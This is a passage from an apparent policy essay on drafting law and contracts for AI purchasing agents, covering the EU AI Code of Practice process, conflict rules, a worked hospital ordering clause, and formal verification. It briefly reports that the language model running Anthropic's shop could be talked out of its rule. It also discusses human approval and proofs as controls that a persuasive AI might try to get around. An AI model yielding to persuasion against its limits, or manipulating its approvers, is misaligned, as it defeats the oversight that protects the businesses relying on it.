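| Who chooses the participants | Each state chooses its delegates; the secretariat invites observer organisations | States appoint commissioners; interested groups send observers | The AI Office appoints the chairs and admits stakeholders who apply |
| Who writes | The secretariat | The reporter, with the committee | The chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who decides | Member states, by consensus | Commissioners in committee, then the states by vote | The chairs settle the text; the Commission and member states assess it |
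| Time taken | Just over 20 months from the first formal session on automated contracting to adoption | At least two years, about four for a commercial code article | Just over nine months from the first plenary |
| How technical knowledge enters | Invited experts, observers and any engineers in the delegations | Observers and advisers | Expert chairs, company workshops and written comments |

The Code's speed is impressive, but it is an unfair standard for the other two because the legislature had already decided the main policy questions in the AI Act, which took more than three years to pass. The chairs only had to explain how companies could comply, and no company had to sign. A group that wants to move an $80,000 loss from hospitals to software vendors is making a policy choice, as the Act's legislators did, and will probably need an amount of time closer to theirs.

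Work on the hospital's problem could therefore be divided between a body with authority from legislatures, which should decide who bears the loss, and a smaller expert group, which would work out what counts as a competent quantity check. I expect the Uniform Law Commission's procedure would improve most by adding an engineer as a second reporter, who would help write every draft. The voting rules could probably stay as they are. The European Law Institute already has two people drafting its model terms for automated contracting, though both are law professors. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) had reached its seventh version by May, and the institute had not yet approved it.

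### Following two provisions through the drafts

Under Article 56, the Code should include "key performance indicators as appropriate", meaning figures that show whether a company has done what it promised. An indicator might be the share of serious incidents that a company reports on time. The second draft of the Code included some preliminary examples, but the final Code has no indicators, as MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* points out. The Commission accepted this in its August 2025 assessment because the Code was at an early stage and its signatories varied so much in capacity. It encouraged the signatories to develop indicators later.

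The record doesn't establish that the companies got the indicators removed, though they had the most to fear from numerical targets. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributes that draft's changes to "feedback" in general and doesn't link any change to the people who asked for it. The chairs might also have removed the indicators because they found that nobody had measures good enough to put in a code. They were simplifying the whole text at the time, and the number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final version.

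The first two drafts would have required providers of the most capable models to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that providers might consider, and civil society groups protested. The final Code requires these providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the list of risks they must always address has only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

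The protests seem to have won back some of what had been lost, though again the main evidence is the timing. A drafting group could avoid this uncertainty by recording, next to each change, who asked for it and why the drafters agreed.

### Who could speak, and to whom

The companies that build the models had their own workshops with the chairs. The first was on 23 October 2024, and the fourth round was in late March 2025. MediaLaws complains that civil society organisations, academics and affected people had nothing similar. Each working group had about 300 members, and only ten people, selected in advance, could speak at each meeting. The others could answer polls and questionnaires or type questions. MediaLaws also objects that the short deadlines favoured organisations with several staff to spare over people who had to fit the work around a job or children.

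The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the Code is addressed mainly to providers. This argument has some merit, because only the companies know what a proposed test would cost them or whether it would work on an unreleased model. The AI Office also promised to share the workshop minutes with all participants. In March 2025 the chairs announced plans for extra workshops with civil society and downstream industry, meaning firms that build products on other companies' models, but MediaLaws says stakeholders were never invited to special meetings. Whether or not they were invited after March, the providers had a five-month start, during which two complete drafts came out.

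Some of the complaints are weaker. MediaLaws quotes Article 56 as requiring the "involvement of all interested parties", but the Article requires only that codes take "due account of the needs and interests" of those parties. The Act also gives companies and civil society different roles: the AI Office may invite companies to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society "may support the process". MediaLaws also reports unease that some chairs were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian and one of the world's best-known AI researchers, chaired the group on technical risk mitigation. A rule that excluded him would have deprived the group of much expertise without making it harder for companies to influence the text.

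For purchasing agents, the hospitals and suppliers would be in a similar position to the Code's civil society groups. They would have less money than the vendors and know less about the models, but they would know what a wrong order costs. I would hold their workshops in the same week as the vendors', before anyone writes a first draft, and have the same drafters attend both. If a vendor needs to reveal a trade secret, the drafters can hear that part in private and publish a summary of the claim the secret supports.

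### Who signed, and what has happened since

The Commission's list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, included about two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

This is a good result for a voluntary text, but only modest evidence that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. Several of the largest signatories already had safety policies that covered some of the same issues. Companies also had a practical reason to sign, because they can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, at least until European standards bodies finish their own texts. MediaLaws describes a "presumption of compliance", which goes further than the Commission's description, but it acknowledges that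 the Code does not prevent enforcement action against a signatory.

The AI Office promised to be lenient in the first year with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge whether the Code helps avoid disputes, since a contested fine would take years to pass through the EU's courts. Comparing the signatories with Meta will be a better test. If the AI Office asks both for the same information and has similar arguments with both, the Code will have saved less trouble than its organisers hoped.

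### Does drafting together save time and lawsuits?

People often defend joint drafting by arguing that those who help write a rule will accept it sooner and not sue over it. The best evidence comes from negotiated rulemaking in the United States, in which a federal agency forms a committee of affected interests to try to agree on the text of a proposed regulation. The agency then publishes the text for comment as usual. Agencies began using this procedure in the early 1980s, and Congress passed a statute for it in 1990.

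Cary Coglianese, an American law professor, tested whether negotiated rules are finished faster and challenged in court less often in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). Agencies had completed only 35 negotiated rules by 1996, so he concentrated on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used negotiation most. Its negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, against about 3 years for its rules in general. Six of the twelve negotiated rules (50%) ended up in court. Coglianese found that about 26% of all EPA rules were challenged, and 35% of significant rules under two of the agency's main statutes. Supporters of negotiation had relied on a popular estimate of four out of five.

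Philip Harter, who had done much to design the procedure, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000). By his count, negotiation saved about a third of the time. He also argued that the lawsuits against negotiated rules were mostly narrower, and that some concerned points the committee had never settled. Coglianese answered in 2001 and stood by his findings. Much of their disagreement about the time saved depends on when to start and stop measuring, and on which rules count as properly negotiated. Harter has a fair point about the lawsuits, because counting them gives a complaint about one clause the same weight as a challenge to the whole rule.

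Twelve rules is also too small a sample to show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If negotiated rules carried the same 35% risk as other significant rules, six or more lawsuits out of twelve would still occur about one time in five. The figures are much harder to reconcile with the claim that negotiation prevents lawsuits. If it had halved the risk to 17.5%, six or more would occur only about one time in a hundred.

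Coglianese suggests that negotiation creates new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat and whether the agency has kept to the deal. One committee reached agreement on cleaner petrol in 1991. The EPA later added a requirement that favoured ethanol, and the oil industry persuaded a court to strike it down in 1995. The same could happen to a contract statute if vendors and hospitals agreed on a text and the legislature then changed who pays.

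A study by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin (2000) points to a different benefit. They interviewed participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the result and reported learning more. The satisfaction is weak evidence, because people who have spent months on a deal may be inclined to rate it highly. The learning seems to me the main reason to use a mixed group, since lawyers who don't know how agents fail will write bad rules about them. I would not promise a legislature that such a group will finish early or prevent lawsuits.

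The evidence applies only partly to the EU Code, because its participants never had to agree with one another and only commented on a text that others wrote. It applies more directly to a committee on which hospitals, suppliers and vendors try to agree on a position.

### Conflicts of interest

Suppose a law professor advises a company that sells purchasing agents, and sits on a committee deciding whether vendors must pay when their software lacks a quantity check. This is probably not a conflict under the Uniform Law Commission's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which covers only a direct financial gain or loss to the member or reporter. A client's gain does not count unless the client is paying for a particular result. The professor does not have to disclose the work before the appointment, because the Commission regards paid work in the field as a sign of expertise.

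The American Law Institute is stricter with its reporters, the people who write its texts. Under its *Policy Statement and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest* (2020), a conflict can arise whenever a reporter could use the text to advance a position taken in other work. Reporters must disclose such work to the Institute's director in writing before they start, and they should consider their spouses' work too. Every draft carries a notice that readers can ask for copies of the disclosures, although the Institute may redact them. The Institute lets reporters keep their outside work because, as it admits, it pays them too little to justify asking them to give it up.

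The Institute's approach suits AI better. A small number of companies employ or fund many of the people who understand these systems, so excluding everyone with a connection would leave the group short of knowledge. But neither policy goes far enough for a mixed group. The Uniform Law Commission's covers members and reporters, and not observers, who are the people most likely to bring the technical evidence. A vendor's engineer could speak at every meeting without declaring any shares in the company. I would apply the following rules:

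1. Everyone who votes, writes, speaks at meetings or submits text declares their employer, clients in the field, research funding and shareholdings for the past three years. The group publishes the declarations alongside each draft.
2. A person who stands to gain from a provision, or whose client does, may explain it and answer questions but may not write it or vote on it.
3. A lawyer who cannot name a client gives up writing and voting on any provision that affects that client. The American Bar Association's rule, which the Institute applies to members who discuss its drafts, lets a lawyer disclose that a client may benefit without naming it. With so few large AI companies, the name matters.
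4. No example in the text may copy a dispute in which one of the drafters is involved. The Institute already forbids this until the dispute is over, and it is easy to forget when a statute uses worked examples.
5. Some seats go to people with no financial stake. The Oregon Law Commission, in a comparison of conflict rules, describes a committee that has to include three such members of the public.

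The second rule also has to cover organisations. A public committee that partners with a vendor, as one in Delaware has, should not let that vendor write the provisions that will govern the vendor's own product.

### Pay, reasons and dissent

The Virginia Commissioners estimate that the Uniform Law Commission's commissioners donate time worth between $1 million and $2 million per project. The Commission's budget for the 2026 fiscal year is about $5.2 million, of which about 35%, or $1.8 million, goes to studying and drafting acts. The donated time on a single project can therefore be worth as much as the Commission spends on all its studying and drafting in a year. A partner in a large law firm may be able to donate that kind of time, but a purchasing manager at a small rural hospital probably can't.

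Paying ten participants without a sponsor $600 a day for 30 days each would cost $180,000 plus travel, only about a tenth of the Uniform Law Commission's annual drafting budget. The money should come from the body that appoints the group. According to the California Commission on Uniform State Laws (2026), the national conflict code already directs commissioners not to accept pay or expenses from anyone except the Uniform Law Commission or their appointing authority. Companies could still contribute to a common fund, on the Uniform Law Commission's condition that no donor may dictate the content of an act. Participants should receive the same fee whatever position they take.

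American agencies that make binding regulations have to answer the significant objections they receive, and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. Drafters of a model law or voluntary code usually face no such penalty, so the group should commit in advance to publishing a table with each draft that lists every substantial change, who asked for it, what evidence they gave and why the drafters accepted it. The table should do the same for the main requests they refused. If the EU's chairs had spent 20 minutes on each of their 1,600 responses, the work would have taken about 530 hours, or 13 weeks for one person. Many responses overlap, so handling similar ones together would take much less time, but a group with five weeks between drafts would still need staff for the work.

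UNCITRAL's practice of putting reservations on the record is worth copying, but it covers only states. When the chair tests for consensus, nobody formally asks the observers for their views. A mixed group should let any participant, with or without a vote, attach a signed objection of perhaps 300 words to a provision, and should send these objections to the legislature with the text. Each objection should include the wording its author would prefer and, where the dispute is about facts, the evidence that would settle it. For example, a supplier might object that a duty to query unusual orders would delay urgent deliveries. If the supplier gives a figure, such as more than one false alarm per hundred orders, the group can measure this in its next round of tests, and the legislature can find out whether the supplier was right.

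## Writing terms that lawyers and engineers can both apply

Nobody can count false alarms until the text defines which orders a supplier has to query. A lawyer might write only "unusual orders". Lawyers leave such words open on purpose because they cannot foresee every case. An order for 12,000 vials would be strange in an ordinary month and sensible during an epidemic, and a judge looking back can tell the difference. An engineer has to turn "unusual" into a condition that software can test, such as a quantity above 6,000, before the program can run.

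Most contracts need both kinds of wording, but each profession tends to overlook what the other needs. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) reports that programming language researchers mostly build new things in teams, while legal scholars mostly study existing things alone. Burdon (2024) finds that regulators read the same rules in a third way. Mistakes in turning law into code can be expensive. Australia's "robodebt" system wrongly billed people for hundreds of thousands of welfare debts, which led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

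### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) recorded people attempting this kind of translation. They recruited 19 computer scientists and six law students through a large American university. Five computer scientists worked alone, eight worked in pairs, and six each worked with a law student, which made 15 teams.

Each team had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool. The tool would ask debtors a few questions and predict which of their debts would survive bankruptcy. The excerpt covers debts from fraud, family support such as child maintenance, and student loans. Student loans survive unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

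Courts agree that each debt has to be considered separately, so a person who owes child support may still get relief from a student loan. Only two of the 15 tools handled this correctly, one from a pair of computer scientists and the other from a mixed team. Some of the faulty tools stopped asking questions as soon as the user mentioned child support. Others let fraudsters escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right but thought it was what the text said.

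The mixed teams made the same mistakes for different reasons. The law students mostly understood the statute, but they passed it on as an outline or flowchart that often left out people with two kinds of debt. The programmers coded from that document and tended to stick to it even when their partners corrected them aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

None of the nine teams without a law student noticed that "undue hardship" was ambiguous. Six turned the phrase into a question for the user, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left it out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel. All six mixed teams noticed the ambiguity, but five resolved it with a stricter test than courts apply. Many law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled loans for people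 above it. A group drafting a purchasing contract could make the same kind of mistake by choosing whichever limit is easiest to code, and so shift losses from one side to the other without discussing it.

The programmers were also much more confident than the law students. Fifteen of the 19 programmers would have let court clerks record their tool's answer as the official outcome of a case, compared with none of the six law students.

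One of the six mixed teams and one of the nine others succeeded, which is far too little evidence to say whether adding a lawyer helps. The participants had only a few hours and did not have to follow professional testing practices. They also worked in 2021, before AI could write most of the code. Faster coding would not have fixed the main problem, though, because most teams were coding the wrong rule.

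The mixed team that succeeded kept returning to the statute together. The law student read out court decisions, asked what each program file did, and finally wrote the instructions in the if-then form that programmers use. *Catala* (2021), which introduced a programming language for statutes, recommends a similar arrangement, in which a lawyer and a programmer work side by side on a single document that holds both the law and the code. The lawyer reviews the code but does not have to write it. The paper reports that in French agencies, by contrast, lawyers write a specification in ordinary language and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute.

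### The same statute, coded separately

People with the same training also encode a statute differently. In an Australian experiment in late 2020, three legally trained research assistants turned sections of the Copyright Act into code. In the first week they worked alone on exceptions for purposes such as research and parody. On average, any two of them had 4.27% of their basic terms in common and none of their rules. At the start of the second week they met for two hours to agree on terms, then coded other sections alone. The overlap rose to 57.64% for terms but only 1.01% for rules.

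Some of the gap arose only because the coders had formatted the same term in different ways. Once the researchers corrected the formatting, the overlap in terms was 39.62% in the first week and 84.86% in the second, while the overlap in rules was 16.85% and then 38.72%. Three people coded different sections each week, so nobody can say exactly how much the meeting contributed, but it took only two hours and the improvement was large.

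Other differences changed the legal meaning of the coded rules. One coder treated "research or study" as a single idea, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. One of the three also left out the "must" when coding a list of matters that a decision-maker must consider.

Counting the rules that encodings share understates how much coders agree, because the same logic can be written in many ways. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) instead compares encodings by the decisions they produce. Several AI models encoded ten legal provisions, and the researchers collected 148 situations in which the encodings gave different answers, each described in plain words. For example, four models read a biometric data provision as exempting any use by law enforcement, while the other four also required that the data had been lawfully acquired. Another disagreement came from a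 simple coding error.

This method shows a lawyer which wording to check, though not which reading is right. A drafting group could give its text to several models before anyone signs it. If the models read a passage differently, the wording is probably unclear. If they agree, they may still share a misreading, so a lawyer should check some of those passages too.

*Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) recommends a shared glossary, common coding guidelines and repeated tests on realistic scenarios until errors fall below an agreed level. It also warns about conditions that seem too obvious to write down. A coder who assumes that people in wheelchairs do not run may not mention them in a rule against running in quiet areas, and the program will then have no way to exclude them. Everybody at the hospital may likewise know that the drug comes in packs of ten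 and not think to write it down.

### A clause for the hospital

Suppose the hospital and its regular supplier are writing a framework contract. A bad first draft might read:

> The Buyer's AI agent shall act reasonably and shall not place unusually large orders.

The supplier's engineer has to turn "unusually large" into code, and decides to flag any order more than ten times the average. The hospital's average order is 4,000 vials, so an order for 40,000 is exactly ten times that and goes through. The draft also puts the duty on software, which cannot owe one, and leaves out what happens to an order that breaks the rule. The parties would again have to argue about the law of mistake.

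More precision does not necessarily help. An engineer could code "any order above 6,000 vials is void" in a minute. But the agent could still order 5,900 vials every day, and the hospital could not buy 12,000 in an epidemic even if its chief pharmacist asked for them. If the market price rose after a large order that both sides had wanted, the supplier could also use the word "void" to escape it.

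The drafters could build a better clause in this order:

1. Agree on the legal aim. A large order should bind the hospital only if a person there approved it, and the supplier should know before shipping whether it has a deal.
2. Choose an event that both sides can observe. "The agent made a mistake" is unsuitable because the supplier cannot see the hospital's instructions. Both sides can see that their systems have confirmed an order.
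3. Set limits on money and quantity, and the period they cover. With a limit of $50,000 every seven days, the agent could spend $650,000 a quarter. A 90-day period would catch the regular quarterly order whenever it went in a few days early. Sixty days avoids both problems.
4. List what each side must log, so that neither has to rely on the other's records.
5. Write test cases with their correct results, and attach them to the contract.
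6. State the consequence, including what happens if the supplier ships too soon or the pharmacy starts using the goods.
7. Identify the questions that a judge should answer.

The result might look like this:

> 1. An order takes effect when both parties' systems have confirmed it, unless it is over the limit.
> 2. An order is over the limit if it and all orders for the same product that took effect without approval in the previous 60 days together exceed 6,000 single vials or $50,000 including tax and delivery.
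> 3. An order over the limit binds neither party until a person named in Schedule 1 approves it, on a page that the Buyer's AI agent cannot open. The Seller's system must request approval at once. If no approval arrives within two working days, the order lapses.
> 4. For every order, each party must record the time, the product, the number of single vials, the total price, the 60-day totals, the version of its AI agent and the name of any person who gave approval. Each party must keep the record for six years.
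> 5. If the Seller ships an order that has not taken effect, it must pay for the return. The Buyer must pay the agreed price for any vials it uses, but using them does not approve the rest.
> 6. This clause does not excuse bad faith or prevent the Buyer from arguing that the Seller knew or should have known that an order within the limit was a mistake.

Under paragraph 5, the hospital does not ratify a whole order by using some of the vials. Paragraph 6 is for the judge to apply, and engineers should not try to code it. The parties may want to move the figures in paragraph 2 to a schedule, which is easier to revise as agents improve.

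The test cases should include awkward combinations, because the teams studied by Escher and colleagues mostly failed on people with more than one kind of debt. Prices in the table include tax and delivery, and each row starts with no earlier orders.

| Order | Correct result | Coding mistake that it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 vials at $10 | Takes effect | A limit that blocks normal orders |
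| 40,000 vials at $12 | Waits for approval | No working limit |
| 5,000 vials at $10, exactly $50,000 | Takes effect | Testing for "at least" instead of "more than" |
| 4,000 vials at $12.60, or $50,400 | Waits for approval | Checking only the quantity |
| 4,000 packs of ten at $10 a pack | Waits for approval | Counting packs as vials |
| 3,500 vials at $7, then the same again 30 days later | The second order waits for approval | Checking each order separately |
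| 40,000 vials at $12, with approval on the third working day | Lapses | No deadline |

The lawyer should predict each result before the engineer runs the program, and should attend the test. The parties could then run the program on three years of real orders. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) notes that researchers have usually checked encoded laws against answers written by authors or experts, or against official software. It instead uses records of real outcomes, such as insurers' decisions. The hospital could similarly compare the program's results with what its staff did at the time. If a manager cancelled an order that the clause would have allowed, the limit may be too high.

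The parties could also use real orders to measure the false-alarm rate that worries the supplier. Suppose the hospital places 3,000 orders a year under similar limits, and one in a hundred waits for approval unnecessarily. At ten minutes each, those 30 requests would take five hours a year, which would cost far less than a loss of $80,000. The delay could matter more than the work if the drug is urgent, so Schedule 1 should name somebody who is on duty at night.

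### The European Law Institute's draft terms

The hospital could use some of the model terms that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting for the European Law Institute in a joint project with UNCITRAL. The terms would let businesses adopt the substance of the Model Law by contract where no legislature has enacted it. Two firms could put them in a framework contract, or an online marketplace could put them in the conditions that govern deals between its users. The terms are still an unadopted draft and have no track record in disputes.

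Most of the draft consists of options. The most important ones define an "unexpected outcome", which is an action that may not bind the party whose system took it:

- An action outside the parameters or purposes in the contract. The order for 40,000 vials would qualify if the contract contained the 6,000 limit.
- An action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the kind of system and its purposes. A judge would have to decide this.
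- An action that deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract. The hospital's instruction to buy 4,000 vials would probably settle the matter, but the supplier had no way of seeing it.

The contract-based definition suits the hospital and its regular supplier best because both sides can test it. The reasonableness definition is more useful when the parties cannot predict what they will trade.

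The draft also offers four rules on what a party must do about an unexpected outcome. Under one, the party is not bound. Another lets it object promptly, but the order is cancelled only if the other side agrees, which would not help the hospital much against a supplier that wanted its $480,000. A third requires prompt notice but leaves unclear what happens if the party gives none. Under the last, a party that fails to give prompt notice is bound. This last rule is the best choice for a drug whose price changes, because it adds the duty of prompt notice missing from article 8 of the Model Law. The parties should still replace "prompt" with a number of hours or days.

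The parties can also restrict which AI systems they use by listing particular systems, setting technical or functional requirements, or allowing any suitable system. Under one option, a party that uses a system outside the agreed range is bound by whatever that system does, must compensate the other side for resulting losses, and may lose the right to reject unexpected outcomes. A list of named systems could expose the hospital to these consequences if its vendor changed the underlying model overnight, as has happened at Andon Market. Functional requirements, such as "cannot open the approval page", would be safer.

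### The Legal Context Protocol

A well-written clause may not help if the two sides later disagree about which version of the terms applied. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, published on 24 June 2026, presents an open standard for proving what the terms were. Under the protocol, a supplier puts a small file at a fixed address on its website, where any AI agent can find it. The file links to the supplier's terms. The buyer's agent downloads the terms and checks them against a fingerprint the supplier has quoted. It then pays, and the payment record includes the fingerprint.

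The fingerprint is a hash, a string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file. Changing even a comma in the terms produces a different string. If the parties later have a dispute, either side can recalculate the hash from its own copy and compare it with the one in the payment record. A draft on the Legal Context Protocol site describes three ways to accept terms. For very small purchases, paying is enough. For larger ones, the buyer signs the hash first. If the agents have negotiated the terms, both sides sign.

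The Legal Context Protocol site names Integra Ledger as the protocol's creator and main technical steward, and the Association as the other steward. Google, IBM, Circle and Wayfair are among the founding contributors. The launch announcement gives no figures on use, and a company's listing as a contributor does not show that its agents rely on the protocol.

The protocol would not have stopped the order for 40,000 vials, because by design it cannot block or slow a transaction. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol does not solve model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. The protocol also does not make an agreement enforceable. A court could be certain which terms the agent had downloaded and still decide that they did not bind the hospital.

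Even the proof depends on how much of the standard a supplier adopts. The May 2026 version of Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* required only one field, the link to the terms, and made the hash optional. A supplier that published only the link could replace the linked document without the protocol recording the change. The hospital should therefore insist on the hash and keep its own copies of the terms.

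The file can also state how the parties will settle disputes. According to the Legal Context Protocol site, more than 170 countries enforce the Association's arbitration awards under the New York Convention, an arbitration treaty. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that in July a consortium launched a competing standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution. If the hospital's agent supports one standard and the supplier's agent supports the other, their framework contract will have to specify which applies.

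### Software that checks compliance continuously

The clause's limit works only if some software checks each order before it takes effect. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), Marino and Lane, two researchers at Cambridge, propose a more ambitious version of this idea for laws such as the EU's AI Act. They argue that AI systems change too often for people to check them by hand. In their design, a program called the Inspector continually examines the AI system. When it finds a violation, it reports the rule and the faulty part to a second program, the Mechanic, which repairs the system and triggers another inspection.

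This is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane also propose a benchmark for judging future systems. They want the Inspector to have complete and current information, because data even a fraction of a second old could lead to a wrong answer. The Inspector also needs a way to verify information that comes from somebody else. Verification would be a problem for the supplier, because it cannot look inside the hospital's agent. Proving facts about a system without giving access to it is an open research problem.

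Marino and Lane consider false passes especially harmful, because the Mechanic does not fix the fault. But a checker that relies on judgement will also produce many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose one order in a thousand is bad, and the checker catches 99% of bad orders but also flags 1% of good ones. Among 10,000 orders, it would flag about ten bad ones and 100 good ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Staff who see ten false alarms for every real one may stop reading the alarms.

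The limits in the hospital's clause avoid this problem because the program only has to add and compare numbers. An AI checker could help with paragraph 6, for instance by flagging an order for an unfamiliar drug, provided a person decides what to do about it. Kolt and colleagues similarly distinguish formal guarantees from probabilistic specifications, which a system is only likely to meet.

The Mechanic is harder to justify in a contract. Marino and Lane want it to edit code and retrain models without waiting for a person, since waiting would lose some of the speed. A supplier that had agreed to deal with one system could be dealing with a different one the next morning, and the repaired system might no longer be eligible under the European Law Institute's terms. The hospital could let the software hold an order automatically but require a person to approve any change to the agent.

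### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark propose "provable contracts", in which secure hardware allows an action only if it meets formally specified conditions. They describe these as a generalisation of smart contracts that could also control physical equipment. An AI could write both the software and a mathematical proof that the software meets the conditions, and a much simpler program would check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI, because a wrong proof would fail the check however clever the AI was.

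The quantity limit shows how such a proof works. Let *S* be the number of vials in orders that took effect without approval in the last 60 days, and let *q* be the quantity in a new order. The program lets the order through without approval only if *S* + *q* ≤ 6,000. *S* starts at zero. Each order that goes through without approval raises *S* to *S* + *q*, which the program has just checked is at most 6,000. Old orders dropping out of the 60 days can only make *S* smaller. *S* therefore never exceeds 6,000, whatever the AI agent orders and in any sequence.

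Testing cannot provide this assurance. By the 3/*n* rule for rare errors, ruling out a failure rate above one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean trials, and those trials might not include the trick that a hostile supplier later found. A system with a proved limit also cannot be persuaded to exceed it, whereas the language model that ran Anthropic's shop could be talked out of its rule. This makes Omohundro's idea attractive for AGI, which might be far better at persuasion than any human seller, although an AGI could still try to persuade the person who approves large orders.

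The proof covers only the program it describes. If two servers handle orders at the same moment, each may read *S* = 0 and approve 4,000 vials, so a proof that assumes one order at a time would not apply. The proof also assumes that the quantity field contains single vials, that the clock is right, and that the agent cannot accept an offer by email instead.

AI has made the formal part of this work much easier. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) reports on AI models that wrote checkable specifications of a production protocol. In the simplest format, Claude Fable and Opus scored 100%, Sonnet 99.4% and Haiku 95.8%. Every remaining error in that format concerned meaning. One of Sonnet's specifications copied the main table of rules word for word but missed a separate rule on overrides. The hospital would have a similar problem if a specification contained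 both limits but left out the approval page.

A proof also cannot correct a badly chosen rule. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) discusses The DAO, an investment fund that ran on smart contracts. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to take cryptocurrency worth tens of millions of dollars. If the code was the whole contract, as some enthusiasts believed, the attacker had only done what the contract allowed. A proof that nobody could withdraw more than their share would have prevented the theft, but only if someone had thought to prove it.

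Good faith is harder still. Suppose the supplier sells the hospital 4,000 vials at $10, knowing that they expire in a month and that the hospital takes three months to use them. The order is within both limits, and every proof holds. Whether the supplier should have mentioned the expiry date depends on what the hospital could have found out, what sellers of this drug normally disclose, and what the two had already told each other. An engineer could prove only that the supplier had met a formal definition of good faith, and choosing that definition would mean deciding the legal question in advance.

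The parties can narrow the question by agreeing on standards for measuring good faith. The Uniform Commercial Code allows this as long as the standards are not manifestly unreasonable, but it does not let the parties exclude the duty itself. The hospital could require at least six months of shelf life, which software can check. A judge would still have to deal with situations that nobody had foreseen.

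AI could help the judge with part of that work. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), six models chose the missing clause from four options for each of 119 recent commercial contracts. They were right 87% of the time. But fifteen contracts produced about three-quarters of the errors, and all six models failed on the same five. That would almost never happen if their errors were independent, so asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems. A model could probably tell an arbitrator whether sellers usually disclose expiry dates, but to find out whether this supplier kept quiet deliberately, the arbitrator would need the supplier's emails, its staff's testimony and its agent's logs.

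## Building change into the law

The hospital and its supplier can change their $50,000 limit in an afternoon by signing a new schedule. A legislature that put the same limit in a statute would have to pass a second statute to change it, unless the first provided another way. Passing a second statute is hard. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives.

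Suppose a legislature enacts this cap on what an AI agent may spend without human approval:

> If an order would bring an AI agent's unapproved purchases from one seller to more than $50,000 in 60 days, the order has no effect until a person at the buyer approves it.

The $50,000 figure will probably be wrong within a few years, and nobody can say today in which direction. More reliable buying agents would make it needlessly strict, and more persuasive selling agents would make it too loose.

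### Standards that judges apply

The legislature could leave the number out and require every business to take "reasonable care" to limit what its agent can spend. This standard doesn't need to be amended, because a judge asks what was reasonable at the time of the order.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A careful person takes a precaution if its cost is less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of a loss without the precaution and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose human approval costs the hospital $10 an order, for ten minutes of a manager's time. If one unapproved order in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $80,000, skipping approval costs $80 an order on average, so the hospital should require it. If agents improve until only one order in 20,000 goes wrong, the average falls to $4 and the hospital can reasonably stop requiring approval.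 Under this formula, the duty to get approval ends once the error rate falls to one order in 8,000, without legislators having to amend the law.

Judges rarely do this arithmetic openly, and they seldom have a good estimate of *P*. They also rule only after a loss, so a hospital that stops asking for approval in March may learn three years later that a court thinks it should have waited another year.

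Regulators can apply a broad standard sooner than courts can, but they may disagree with one another. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe how the UK asked its existing regulators to apply common principles to AI. The government had warned in its 2021 strategy that this could produce inconsistent or contradictory approaches across sectors. A supplier that sells to both hospitals and banks might then have to meet two different standards of reasonable care. Ritchie and colleagues propose a single flexible regulator that works from principles for the most advanced AI development. This would keep the broad wording but avoid most of the inconsistency.

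### Compute thresholds and capability tests

A trigger is a measurable condition that brings a legal duty into force or changes it. The two best-known AI triggers are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, sets its threshold at 10^26.

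Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, enough to fall under the EU's presumption but not SB 53.

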